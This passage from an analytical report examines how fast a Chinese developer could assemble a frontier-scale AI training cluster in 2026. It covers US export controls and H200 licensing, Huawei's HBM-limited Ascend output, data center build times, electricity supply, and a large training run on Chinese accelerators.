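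According to a reader's comment on the first article, a Chinese government speech put the country's AI computing at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit calculations, as Chinese statistics usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China. The capacity inside China is also the part that Beijing could most easily requisition.

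On paper, 1.8 million H100e is more than Colossus 2 has. But it includes chips from Nvidia, AMD and at least ten Chinese designers, and training code written for one company's chips usually needs a lot of work to run on another's. The largest group of similar chips is about 650,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, equivalent to about 499,000 H100e if they perform as promised. China also bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s. Each has about 15% of an H100's computing speed, so together they add only 224,000 H100e, and connecting them would take an enormous network.

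These chips also have many owners. ChinaTalk's model of training demand includes five large companies, ten mid-sized labs and five state or military organizations. The government would have to link their data centers or move the chips. Moving the chips would take them offline for weeks or months and require another building with enough power.

Taking over existing capacity could also displace its current users. ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese developers together use about 298 million H100e-hours a year for training. A single three-month run on 500,000 H100e would use about 1.1 billion, nearly four times as much. If most of China's chips are idle, the government could find that capacity without shutting down many services. If the true total is nearer 1.4 million, or if the idle chips are still in boxes, it would have to take machines from companies' customers.

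The quickest plan would probably leave most of the chips where they are. The government could move users off a few of the largest clusters that have a single type of chip and onto the chips scattered across other sites, which would leave far fewer sites to link. Musk is trying to make the same exchange with rented chips.

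## What Chinese buyers can legally import under US export controls

By December 2026, Chinese companies had no dependable legal way to import the accelerators for a frontier-scale cluster. Washington approved exports of about 879,000 advanced chips in the six months to May, but Beijing kept most of them out of the mainland, and Nvidia stopped shipping in November. The largest reported delivery to a single company was about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what the smallest reference cluster needs. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong in early November, so a Chinese rival's wait depends on Beijing as well as Washington.

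### What the controls cover

The US restricts exports to China of finished accelerators, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that goes into them, and chipmaking equipment. Buying accelerators would be the quickest way for a Chinese rival to assemble a frontier-scale cluster. The limits on memory and equipment reduce the number of accelerators China can make itself.

For accelerators, the rules use a score called total processing performance:

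score = peak operations per second, in trillions × bits per operation

An H100 or H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A GB200 scores about 40,000. A chip generally needs a license for export to China if it scores 4,800 or more, though the limit can be as low as 1,600 for chips that pack their computing power into a small area.

Since December 2024, the US has controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold on its own. HBM inside an accelerator counts as part of the accelerator. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire points out that the H200 contains a type of memory banned for export to China by itself.

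The most important equipment is for lithography, which projects circuit patterns onto wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship them to China. US rules also prohibit Chinese companies from having their AI chips made at TSMC instead. A new rule in November left manufacturers fewer ways to show that a Chinese customer's advanced chip is not a restricted one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

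Most of these goods come from Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands. The US claims authority over many of them because their makers use American technology or equipment, and it relies on allied governments to restrict much of the rest.

### How a license works

The exporter applies for a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, and names the chip, quantity, buyer and intended use. BIS presumes it will refuse applications for the best accelerators. In a case-by-case review, it instead checks each application against a list of conditions. A license lets the exporter ship up to a set quantity, but it doesn't require Nvidia to ship the chips or China to let them in.

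BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review in January 2026. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200 chips to China* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to ship the chips through the US to China. This let the US government collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

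Exports to China also could not exceed 50% of the number sold in the US, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns in House*. If BIS applies that cap to each model separately, the cap on H200s will tighten as American buyers move to newer chips.

### How the rules changed

| Date | Change | Best Nvidia chip China could legally buy |
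|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US requires licenses for chips as capable as the A100 | A800, later the H800 |
| October 2023 | The US closes the gap that allowed those two chips | H20 |
| April 2025 | The US requires a license for the H20 | Nothing comparable |
| July 2025 | The US agrees to license the H20 again | H20 |
| January 2026 | BIS starts reviewing H200 applications case by case | H200 |
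| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the H200 | RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card |

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that had both a high score and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The 2023 rule dropped the link-speed criterion, so Nvidia designed the H20, which scores 2,368.

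The H20 is slow at calculation but has fast memory, which makes it better suited to serving users than to training. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, still objected when Nvidia prepared to resume sales in 2025. According to Wccftech, he said the H20 had played a significant role in the rise of companies like DeepSeek. Beijing then discouraged its companies from buying the H20.

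In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. He had already declined to allow the B30A, a China-specific version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip.

### What happened to the H200s

The best figures on licenses come from Congress. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed requests to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and approvals for more than 879,000. Most of them seem to have stopped somewhere between the license and a mainland data center:

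| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Exporters requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| The US approved, same period | 879,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Beijing might admit, as reported in July | fewer than 200,000 |
| Nvidia sold, quarter to 25 October | about 89,000 |
| Largest reported delivery to one company | about 10,000 |

If all the approved chips were H200s, they would total 879,000 H100e, or about 60% of Colossus 2. No single company could have used all of them. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report, lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Tencent's allowance would have been enough for the smallest reference cluster, but not for the middle one.

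Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that H200 deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, although more buyers had licenses. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, described the first deliveries on 21 August, seven months after BIS changed its policy. Even then, companies had to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland.

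In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. This was about 2% of its data center revenue. At $27,000 per H200 (Prior, 2026, *$5.4 Billion In Nvidia Chips Sit Idle In Hong Kong*), $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips. At $35,000 each, which might be closer if the revenue includes servers or the tariff, it would buy about 69,000. On either estimate, a quarter's sales to the whole country would not fill the smallest reference cluster.

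Far fewer seem to have reached the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), also from Reuters, reports that several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. If "several" means three to five, that is 30,000 to 50,000 chips. Small quantities of other chips arrived through intermediaries.

The Hong Kong stockpile is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia sold to China in the quarter, and earlier deliveries were small. (The $5.4 billion in Prior's headline is an arithmetic error.) Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of these chips as sold, or the stockpile estimate, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high.

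Whether the chips are delivered could depend largely on who owns them. If Chinese companies have already paid for them, Beijing could release up to 600,000 H100e, twice the middle reference cluster, and trucks could deliver them within weeks. If Nvidia still controls them, they may stay where they are because it has decided to stop shipping. Running them all in Hong Kong instead would be unrealistic because they would need more than a gigawatt of facility power, around a tenth of the city's peak demand.

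### Why the shipments stopped

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

One likely reason is that Nvidia would gain little by sending more chips when several hundred thousand are already waiting in Hong Kong. It can also use its scarce memory and packaging for Blackwell and Rubin, which customers elsewhere are queuing to buy.

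The politics had also become much worse. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 licenses, had resigned five days earlier after allegations that included an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. The day before Kress spoke, BIS filed a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace," according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Two days later, the House committee published the license data and said that Nvidia had asked to sell through possible fronts for smugglers. Normal sales look unlikely to resume soon.

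### Why Beijing kept the chips out

Beijing's caution is surprising because Chinese companies clearly want the chips. At the end of October, a dealer was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or more than 750,000 yuan per chip including the rest of the server. That was about three times the price a year earlier. A more reliable figure is the 437,350 yuan each that a university paid for two H200s that month, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026). That is roughly $65,000, well over twice the price Prior gives.

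The Chinese government seems to want foreign chips only where Chinese ones are weakest. In July, The Information reported that officials had told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should use Chinese processors first for serving users. Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, whom Prior quotes, infers that the government doesn't consider a short-term advantage decisive and expects to replace US chips in the medium term.

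McGuire, by contrast, thought the earlier refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. US approval of the H200, a much better chip, tested that idea, and Beijing still admitted only a small number. It may have been holding out for Blackwell, but Elmgren's explanation fits the events more simply.

### Permission to buy a weaker chip

Chinese companies have tried to compensate for the export controls by buying graphics cards. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore* describes the card as the most powerful Nvidia product they can legally obtain.

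Nvidia can't make nearly enough RTX PRO 5500s to meet Chinese demand. In October it expected to fill only 5–10% of the orders, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. That would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* reported that Nvidia could fill only 1% of $70 billion in orders. That would be $700 million, or about 60,000 cards at the same list price.

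These graphics cards would help a rival less than one would expect from the numbers, because they generally have slower memory than accelerators and lack the fast direct links that large training runs rely on. Companies could still use them to run models for customers, which would free better chips for training.

### How the controls cause delay

The simplest effect is that a rival runs out of chips to buy. Each H200 counts as one H100e, so the recent delivery rates convert directly into waiting times:

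| Cluster | Newcomer buying from Nvidia outside China | One Chinese buyer getting all 89,000 H200s a quarter | One Chinese buyer getting 10,000 a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 4–7 months | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 300,000 H100e | 7–10 months | 10 months | 7.5 years |
| 1,475,000 H100e | 15–18 months | just over 4 years | 37 years |

The last column assumes that the reported 10,000 chips per company arrived over about three months. At that rate a cluster would take 37 years, so in practice a company that has to rely on legal imports can't build one of that size. The middle column shows the effect of Beijing giving every imported chip to one company, but that rate has fallen to zero since November.

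Older chips also make each cluster harder to build, because a rival has to install and connect more of them. The middle reference cluster would take 300,000 H200s or 2 million H20s, compared with about 120,000 GB200s. The H200s would need about 417 MW of IT power at the efficiency Colossus 1 had when it opened. The same computing capacity would need 254 MW at the present efficiency of Colossus 2.

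Uncertain supply makes planning difficult even when sales are legal. Nvidia halted H200 sales ten months after the January rule. A new US campus takes about 16 months to open its first building, so a company that broke ground for H200s in January and built at that pace would still have been building when the supply ended. It could switch to Chinese accelerators, but it would have to change its network and software, and perhaps its cooling. If Nvidia later resumed sales and had to make new H200s, memory and packaging alone would take about 32 weeks.

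Buyers had reason from the start to doubt that the policy would last. Within days, Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department to justify the decision (Moolenaar, 2025). In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to tighten licensing (Roll Call, 2026). A careful company would buy as much as it could before the policy changed, which may be one reason exporters requested 3.4 million chips.

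A shortage of chips doesn't delay a lab in proportion to its size. If the computing used for frontier models grows by the same factor every year, and a Chinese lab's supply grows just as fast from a lower level, its delay is:

delay in years = log(US computing ÷ Chinese computing) ÷ log(yearly growth)

McGuire puts the growth at 4.2 times a year. At that rate, a lab with a third of the leader's computing would be about nine months behind, and one with a tenth would be about 19 months behind. A lab that uses its chips more efficiently or trains for longer could be closer. A lab whose supply grows more slowly than the leader's falls further behind every year. If it started with a third of the leader's computing and only doubled it each year, it would be about 15 months behind after one year and 22 after two.

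### Do the controls work?

McGuire argues that large H200 sales would undo much of the benefit of US export controls. He estimates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing capacity than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029, a boost of at least two to three years. Shared equally among four companies, those chips would have given each enough for a cluster nearly three times as large as the largest one at the time, but only half the size of Colossus 2 today.

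Actual sales were much smaller, at about 3% of McGuire's 3 million chips in the latest quarter, so we can't use 2026 to test his forecast. His two to three years is also an estimate of how long China would take to make that many chips, not how much sooner it would have a particular model. The formula suggests the delay for a model could be shorter.

There is good evidence that the chip shortage hurts Chinese AI companies. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing its biggest constraint, and Chinese companies are paying several times the official price for a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2023. But US controls explain only part of this. Rental prices for AI chips have risen outside China too, and Beijing could ease the shortage by letting the chips now in Hong Kong into the mainland.

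Huang made the main argument against the controls while he ran Nvidia. In 2025 he called them a failure and said they had given Chinese chipmakers energy and government support. Technopolis News reports that in April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country." On this view, every Nvidia chip that the US blocks is a guaranteed sale for Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips. Chinese engineers would also rely less on software written for Nvidia's chips. The argument could be right even though Huang had a strong interest in making it, because Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls.

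The Trump administration shared some of Huang's concern about Huawei when it approved H200 sales to China. In January, its top technology adviser defended the decision in the administration's first public testimony on the change. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing that month that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

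The disagreement depends largely on what limits Chinese chipmaking. Blocking Nvidia helps Huawei grow if Huawei mainly lacks customers and money, but if it mainly lacks equipment and HBM, extra customers just wait longer for the same number of chips. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a shortage of HBM was the constraint on Huawei's output in 2025, which supports the second possibility. Prior quotes a warning from the Center for Technology and Statecraft that continued imports of ASML machines at the pace of 2024 and 2025 could have let China erase much of the US lead. This suggests that the controls on equipment and memory prevent the controls on accelerators from helping Huawei grow.

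Huang is probably right that the controls strengthened Beijing's desire for its own chips, although China had been spending heavily on chipmaking since at least 2014. His remedy of selling H200s was meant to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but it looks weaker after this year because Beijing refused most of them to avoid that dependence. For a rival that wants to train a model in the next two years, McGuire has the better case, because Chinese chipmakers can't expand fast enough in that time to replace the accelerators that the controls keep out.

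## Building in China with Chinese-made accelerators

Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. If one company got a fifth of that output, it could fill the smallest reference cluster in about seven months. A cluster of 1.2 million H100e, in the middle of today's frontier range, would take almost seven years. China can supply the electricity for such a cluster much more easily than the chips.

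### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI bases its forecast for Huawei on memory, which it considers the scarcest part. It estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source, which Ascend chips can use it, and how many chips it would supply. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarizes the results. The last column below uses each chip's peak speed, which is about 0.5 times an H100's for the Ascend 950 and a little under 0.8 times for the older 910C.

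| Source of memory | Chip | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary low-power memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled by 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The two versions of the 950 have the same processor. Huawei had too little HBM for both, so it gave the 950PR slower memory and designed it for prefill, the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt. Prefill requires a lot of calculation but moves relatively little data. The 950DT has HBM and can move data two and a half times as fast.

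The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends this year, but the split is less certain. To estimate smuggled HBM, Epoch looked for unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, attributed the excess to smuggling, and assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative.

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips this year, equivalent to 23 million H100s by Epoch's estimate. Huawei will therefore make a quarter as many chips but add less than 4% as much computing capacity. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges, that second figure reaches only 6%.

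### Why memory is the limit

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls on it began at the end of 2024. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) found that Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between when the controls were announced and when they took effect. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. Huawei will then have to rely on smuggling, slower memory and China's own HBM makers.

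The main Chinese maker is CXMT, which already produces ordinary memory on a large scale. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate how many wafers it can process for HBM each month:

| End of year | Wafers per month for HBM |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT currently gets usable output from only about a quarter of that capacity, because about 35% of the memory dies work and about 70% of the stacks survive assembly. Stacking is difficult because thin dies can crack or warp, and one bad connection can ruin a stack. Ordinary memory also gives CXMT higher profit margins than HBM and more than three times as much storage per wafer. The company's stock-market prospectus didn't mention HBM, but Wang and colleagues expect the government to push the company to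 make more of it.

Epoch's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high for 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM but had not named the supplier. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's output would fall to about 760,000 H100e. Some of them could arrive in 2027 instead, because Epoch allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator.

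Huawei has designed its own HBM and plans to present a design at a chip conference in February 2027, according to the Japanese technology blog すまほん!! (*米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計*, 2026). A better design may make each stack faster, but someone still has to manufacture the stacks.

With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's this year. Epoch expects it to reach about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. The gap has two parts:

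gap in computing capacity = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing per gigabyte of HBM

In this forecast, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, so its total computing is nearly 200 times as large. In 2028, it has 11 times as much HBM and gets 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte, for a total about 100 times as large. China's memory production grows quickly, but Nvidia's processors improve faster than Huawei's, which offsets much of the gain.

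Smuggling would have to reach an implausible scale to change this. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers could supply, it would produce about 11 million H100e, only 11% of Nvidia's output. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at the low price Epoch assumes.

### Why some forecasts are higher

Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that, with unlimited HBM, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, or about 3.9 million H100e. They thought SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make enough processors if it gave Huawei more of its advanced production lines. With only Chinese HBM, they expected 250,000 to 300,000 chips, close to Epoch's 240,000.

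The two forecasts differ mainly in what they count besides Chinese HBM. Patel and colleagues expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025 and considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Epoch thinks some of the stockpile lasted into 2026 and counts 750,000 chips with slower memory. For a rival that can't train on the 950PR, the usable part of Epoch's total is about 500,000 H100e.

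IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) reports a target of up to 1.6 million dies, or single pieces of silicon. Each 910C accelerator contains two processor dies, so 1.6 million would be enough for only 800,000 accelerators.

Epoch's optimistic calculation is that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. It assumes that China increases its production of wafers for HBM about 18-fold from the end of 2026. That output would make Chinese chips a realistic option for several frontier-scale clusters, but it would come too late for a rival starting now.

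### Huawei's next chips

TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) gives the original dates for Huawei's roadmap through 2028. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that the training version of the Ascend 960 will arrive three quarters early.

| Chip | Planned release | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | Slower memory, intended for prefill |
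| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | HBM |
| Ascend 960 | late 2027, training version in early 2027 | About twice the 950's speed |
| Ascend 970 | late 2028 | Close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | No stacked processors yet |
| Ascend 990 | 2030 | First Ascend with stacked processor layers |

An earlier release of the 960 may not add much computing capacity in 2027. In Huawei's 2025 roadmap, the 960 had twice the memory and twice the speed of the 950DT, so a given amount of HBM would supply half as many chips, with about the same total computing capacity.

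SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors in a given area as TSMC, because export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China. Huawei hopes to get around this by stacking two layers of processor circuits, starting with its phone chips. Large AI chips are much harder to stack because they are more likely to contain defects. In Epoch's example, a process that makes good phone dies 70% of the time would make good 800-square-millimeter dies only 12% of the time. A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks and only about 1% of the large ones would work, before any losses from bonding.

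### Other Chinese chipmakers

Cambricon, Huawei's main Chinese competitor, shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025, according to Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Iluvatar CoreX had reportedly delivered about 52,000 by mid-2025, and Biren has disclosed that more than 10,000 of its accelerators are in use. Baidu, Alibaba and several startups also design their own chips.

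Cambricon wants to make 500,000 chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware notes that it needs both production slots at SMIC and scarce HBM. Some of its growth could therefore come from using slots and memory that Huawei would otherwise get. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that both companies are gaining market share as Nvidia loses it, but their larger shares don't necessarily mean that China has more chips in total.

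Epoch estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing capacity in Chinese-made AI chips. If that share holds this year, the other Chinese chipmakers will together add about 220,000 H100e. That is enough in total for two of the smallest reference clusters, but chips from so many companies can't easily work together on one training run.

### What a rival could get

The table uses Huawei's 2026 output and the ratio of power to computing capacity at Horinger, Huawei's data center campus in Inner Mongolia.

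| Cluster | Number of Ascend 950s | All of Huawei's output | One-fifth of its output | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 200,000 | 6 weeks | 7 months | 0.2 GW |
| 300,000 H100e | 600,000 | 4 months | 20 months | 0.6 GW |
| 1,200,000 H100e | 2.4 million | 16 months | 7 years | 2.5 GW |
| 1,475,000 H100e | 2.9 million | 20 months | 8 years | 3.1 GW |

A fifth of Huawei's output would be a very generous allocation. DeepSeek received about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, according to a leaked talk by its founder that Cunningham analyzes. That is about 1% of the Ascend accelerators Huawei will make this year. A company without government support would probably get a share closer to 1% than to a fifth.

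Huawei already can't meet demand in China and has dropped its plans to sell its AI chips abroad for now (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A rival would also have to compete with a planned national data center network that would use 80% Chinese chips (James 2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*). At Epoch's standard construction costs and Horinger's efficiency, $295 billion would pay for about 3.7 million H100e. The Chinese share would equal more than three years of Huawei's current output.

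An order that Huawei can't fill from chips already in production would take longer still. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that turning a new wafer into a finished Ascend takes about eight months, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. The table is also based on output staying at the 2026 rate. Output could fall in 2027 when the foreign memory runs out, unless CXMT expands quickly or Huawei makes more chips with slower memory.

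### Huawei's own campus

Horinger is a useful test of how fast China can build with its own chips, because Huawei doesn't have to wait for another company to sell it accelerators. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows the campus from satellite images:

| Date | What happened | Computing capacity | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Crews began clearing land | 0 | 0 |
| February 2025 | Building 1 was structurally complete; Building 4 lacked only several cooling towers | 0 | 0 |
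| June 2025 | Building 1 was operating | 19,000 H100e | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Building 4 was operating | 41,000 H100e | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Building 5 was operating | 81,000 H100e | 170 MW |
| December 2026 | Epoch expects Building 2 to open | 104,000 H100e | 216 MW |
| February 2028 | Epoch expects Building 6 to open | 141,000 H100e | 351 MW |

The first building at Horinger took 20 months, four months longer than the first buildings at Abilene and New Carlisle. After 34 months, Horinger had 5.5% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 and 14% of its IT power. Abilene reached about 1 million H100 equivalents in 29 months.

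Construction probably determined when Building 1 opened. The building was structurally complete after 16 months and running less than four months later, whereas recent US buildings have taken six to nine months to go from a finished roof to operation.

Building 4, by contrast, was almost finished in February 2025 but didn't start operating for another 15 months. By March 2026 it had its cooling towers, but Epoch saw a crane over the building and no vapor from the towers. Cooling towers don't normally take a year to obtain, so a likely explanation is that Huawei had no chips to spare for the building and didn't hurry to finish it. But a construction problem could also have caused the delay.

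Huawei made enough chips to fill Building 4 many times over. At the end of 2025, Horinger's only working building held about 3% of the computing capacity of the Ascends Huawei made that year, based on the production estimate from Patel and colleagues. Huawei apparently preferred to send the rest elsewhere, including to paying customers. Epoch also cites a report that only about 76% of the racks in the wider Horinger area were occupied, which fits a shortage of chips better than a shortage of buildings.

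If so, a rival with a large allocation of Ascends could build faster than Huawei did. But build times at Horinger don't suggest that Chinese builders would beat the fastest American ones. Epoch says the buildings there took about two years on average from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation, and estimates 550 days for a similar building at Huawei's campus in Wuhu.

### The gigawatt site at Z.AI

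In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had finished a 1 GW data center that uses only Chinese chips. If the site were full, it would be far larger than Horinger. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* notes that Bloomberg's report relied on one unnamed source and that Z.AI had switched on only part of the site.

The gigawatt figure almost certainly refers to the site's planned power supply, not the chips inside it. At Horinger's efficiency, a full site would hold the equivalent of roughly 340,000 to 480,000 H100s, depending on whether the gigawatt includes cooling. To fill the site, Huawei would need to give Z.AI all the accelerators it makes for about five to six months.

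The only figure for installed chips is much smaller. *Z.AI建成1吉瓦数据中心仅用国产芯片 股价涨37%* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 中财网, says the site had at least 10,000 chips. If they were recent Ascends, they would equal about 5,000 to 8,000 H100s, or 1–2% of the site's capacity. The chip count is unconfirmed, and Z.AI may have added many more since July.

Z.AI may also lack the money to fill the site soon. At Epoch's standard costs, a full data center of this size would cost at least $27 billion, and 中财网 reports that Z.AI expected its annual recurring revenue to reach about $1 billion. The company could still fill the site with state support or by leasing the chips. A finished building with a gigawatt connection would also be valuable to any Chinese rival that got accelerators.

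### More electricity to spare

Ascend clusters need a lot of electricity for the computing they provide. The same 1.2 million H100e would require very different amounts of IT power with different chips:

| Site used for comparison | Main chips | Power per H100e | IT power for 1.2 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia GB200 and newer | 0.8 kW | 1.0 GW |
| Horinger | Huawei 910B and 910C | 2.1 kW | 2.5 GW |
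| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 5.3 kW | 6.3 GW |

The last row uses Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026), an estimate for a site with plenty of wind and solar power nearby. The H20 does badly in this comparison because it calculates slowly. Newer Ascends may not improve on Horinger's ratio, since Epoch expects Building 6 to add 135 MW for only 37,000 H100e, or about 3.6 kW each. That estimate leaves about a quarter of the building's chip capacity unused, which may make the new chips look less power-efficient than they are.

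With cooling, a cluster at Horinger's ratio would need 3.0 to 3.5 GW of facility power. Few US utilities could promise that much to one customer soon, but it would be a small addition to China's total demand. China used about 10,400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to its National Energy Administration, about two and a half times as much as the US. Its consumption grew by around 500 terawatt-hours that year, equivalent to 56 GW of continuous demand. The cluster's demand would equal about 6% of that growth.

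China also added about 540 GW of power plants in 2025, around ten times as much as the US. Most of this was wind and solar, which on average produce far less than their capacity. But China still builds coal plants and can use them when wind and solar output falls.

The wait for a connection is harder to compare, because average times for large Chinese data centers aren't readily available. China builds long power lines much faster than the US. State Grid, the country's main grid company, built an 8 GW line of more than 2,000 km from the Baihetan dam to Jiangsu province in about a year and a half, finishing in 2022. That excludes planning, but comparable US projects often take five to ten years or more.

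Fortune (2026) reports that China's investment in generation and transmission has made it easier to add data centers. A rival could place a cluster in Inner Mongolia, which has coal, wind and land, because training doesn't need to happen close to users. It would still need time to build a substation and local lines, but it would probably have electricity long before it had 2 million Ascends.

The extra electricity is also affordable. The Ascend cluster would use up to about 18 terawatt-hours more a year than a cluster as efficient as Colossus 2. At an assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $1 billion a year, which is small compared with the price of the chips.

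### Can developers train frontier models on Ascends?

The best evidence that large training runs can work on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a food-delivery and technology company. In June 2026 it said it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. The model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only about 48 billion for each token, the small piece of text that a model processes at a time. Cunningham calculates the work from Meituan's figure of 35 trillion tokens:

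training operations = 6 × active weights × tokens = 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵

Meituan didn't name the chips but said each had less memory than an 80-gigabyte H800, which rules out the 910C and the 950. Cunningham thinks the older Ascend 910B, or something similar, is the most likely match and estimates that the final run took about 33 days. If the chips were 910Bs, the whole cluster was equivalent to only about 19,000 H100s.

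Meituan also said that the run finished without a training failure forcing it back to an earlier saved state. That would be a considerable improvement over 2025, when *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Huawei's publicly disclosed runs had used only several thousand chips. Nobody outside the company has verified the claim, but Cunningham finds it technically plausible.

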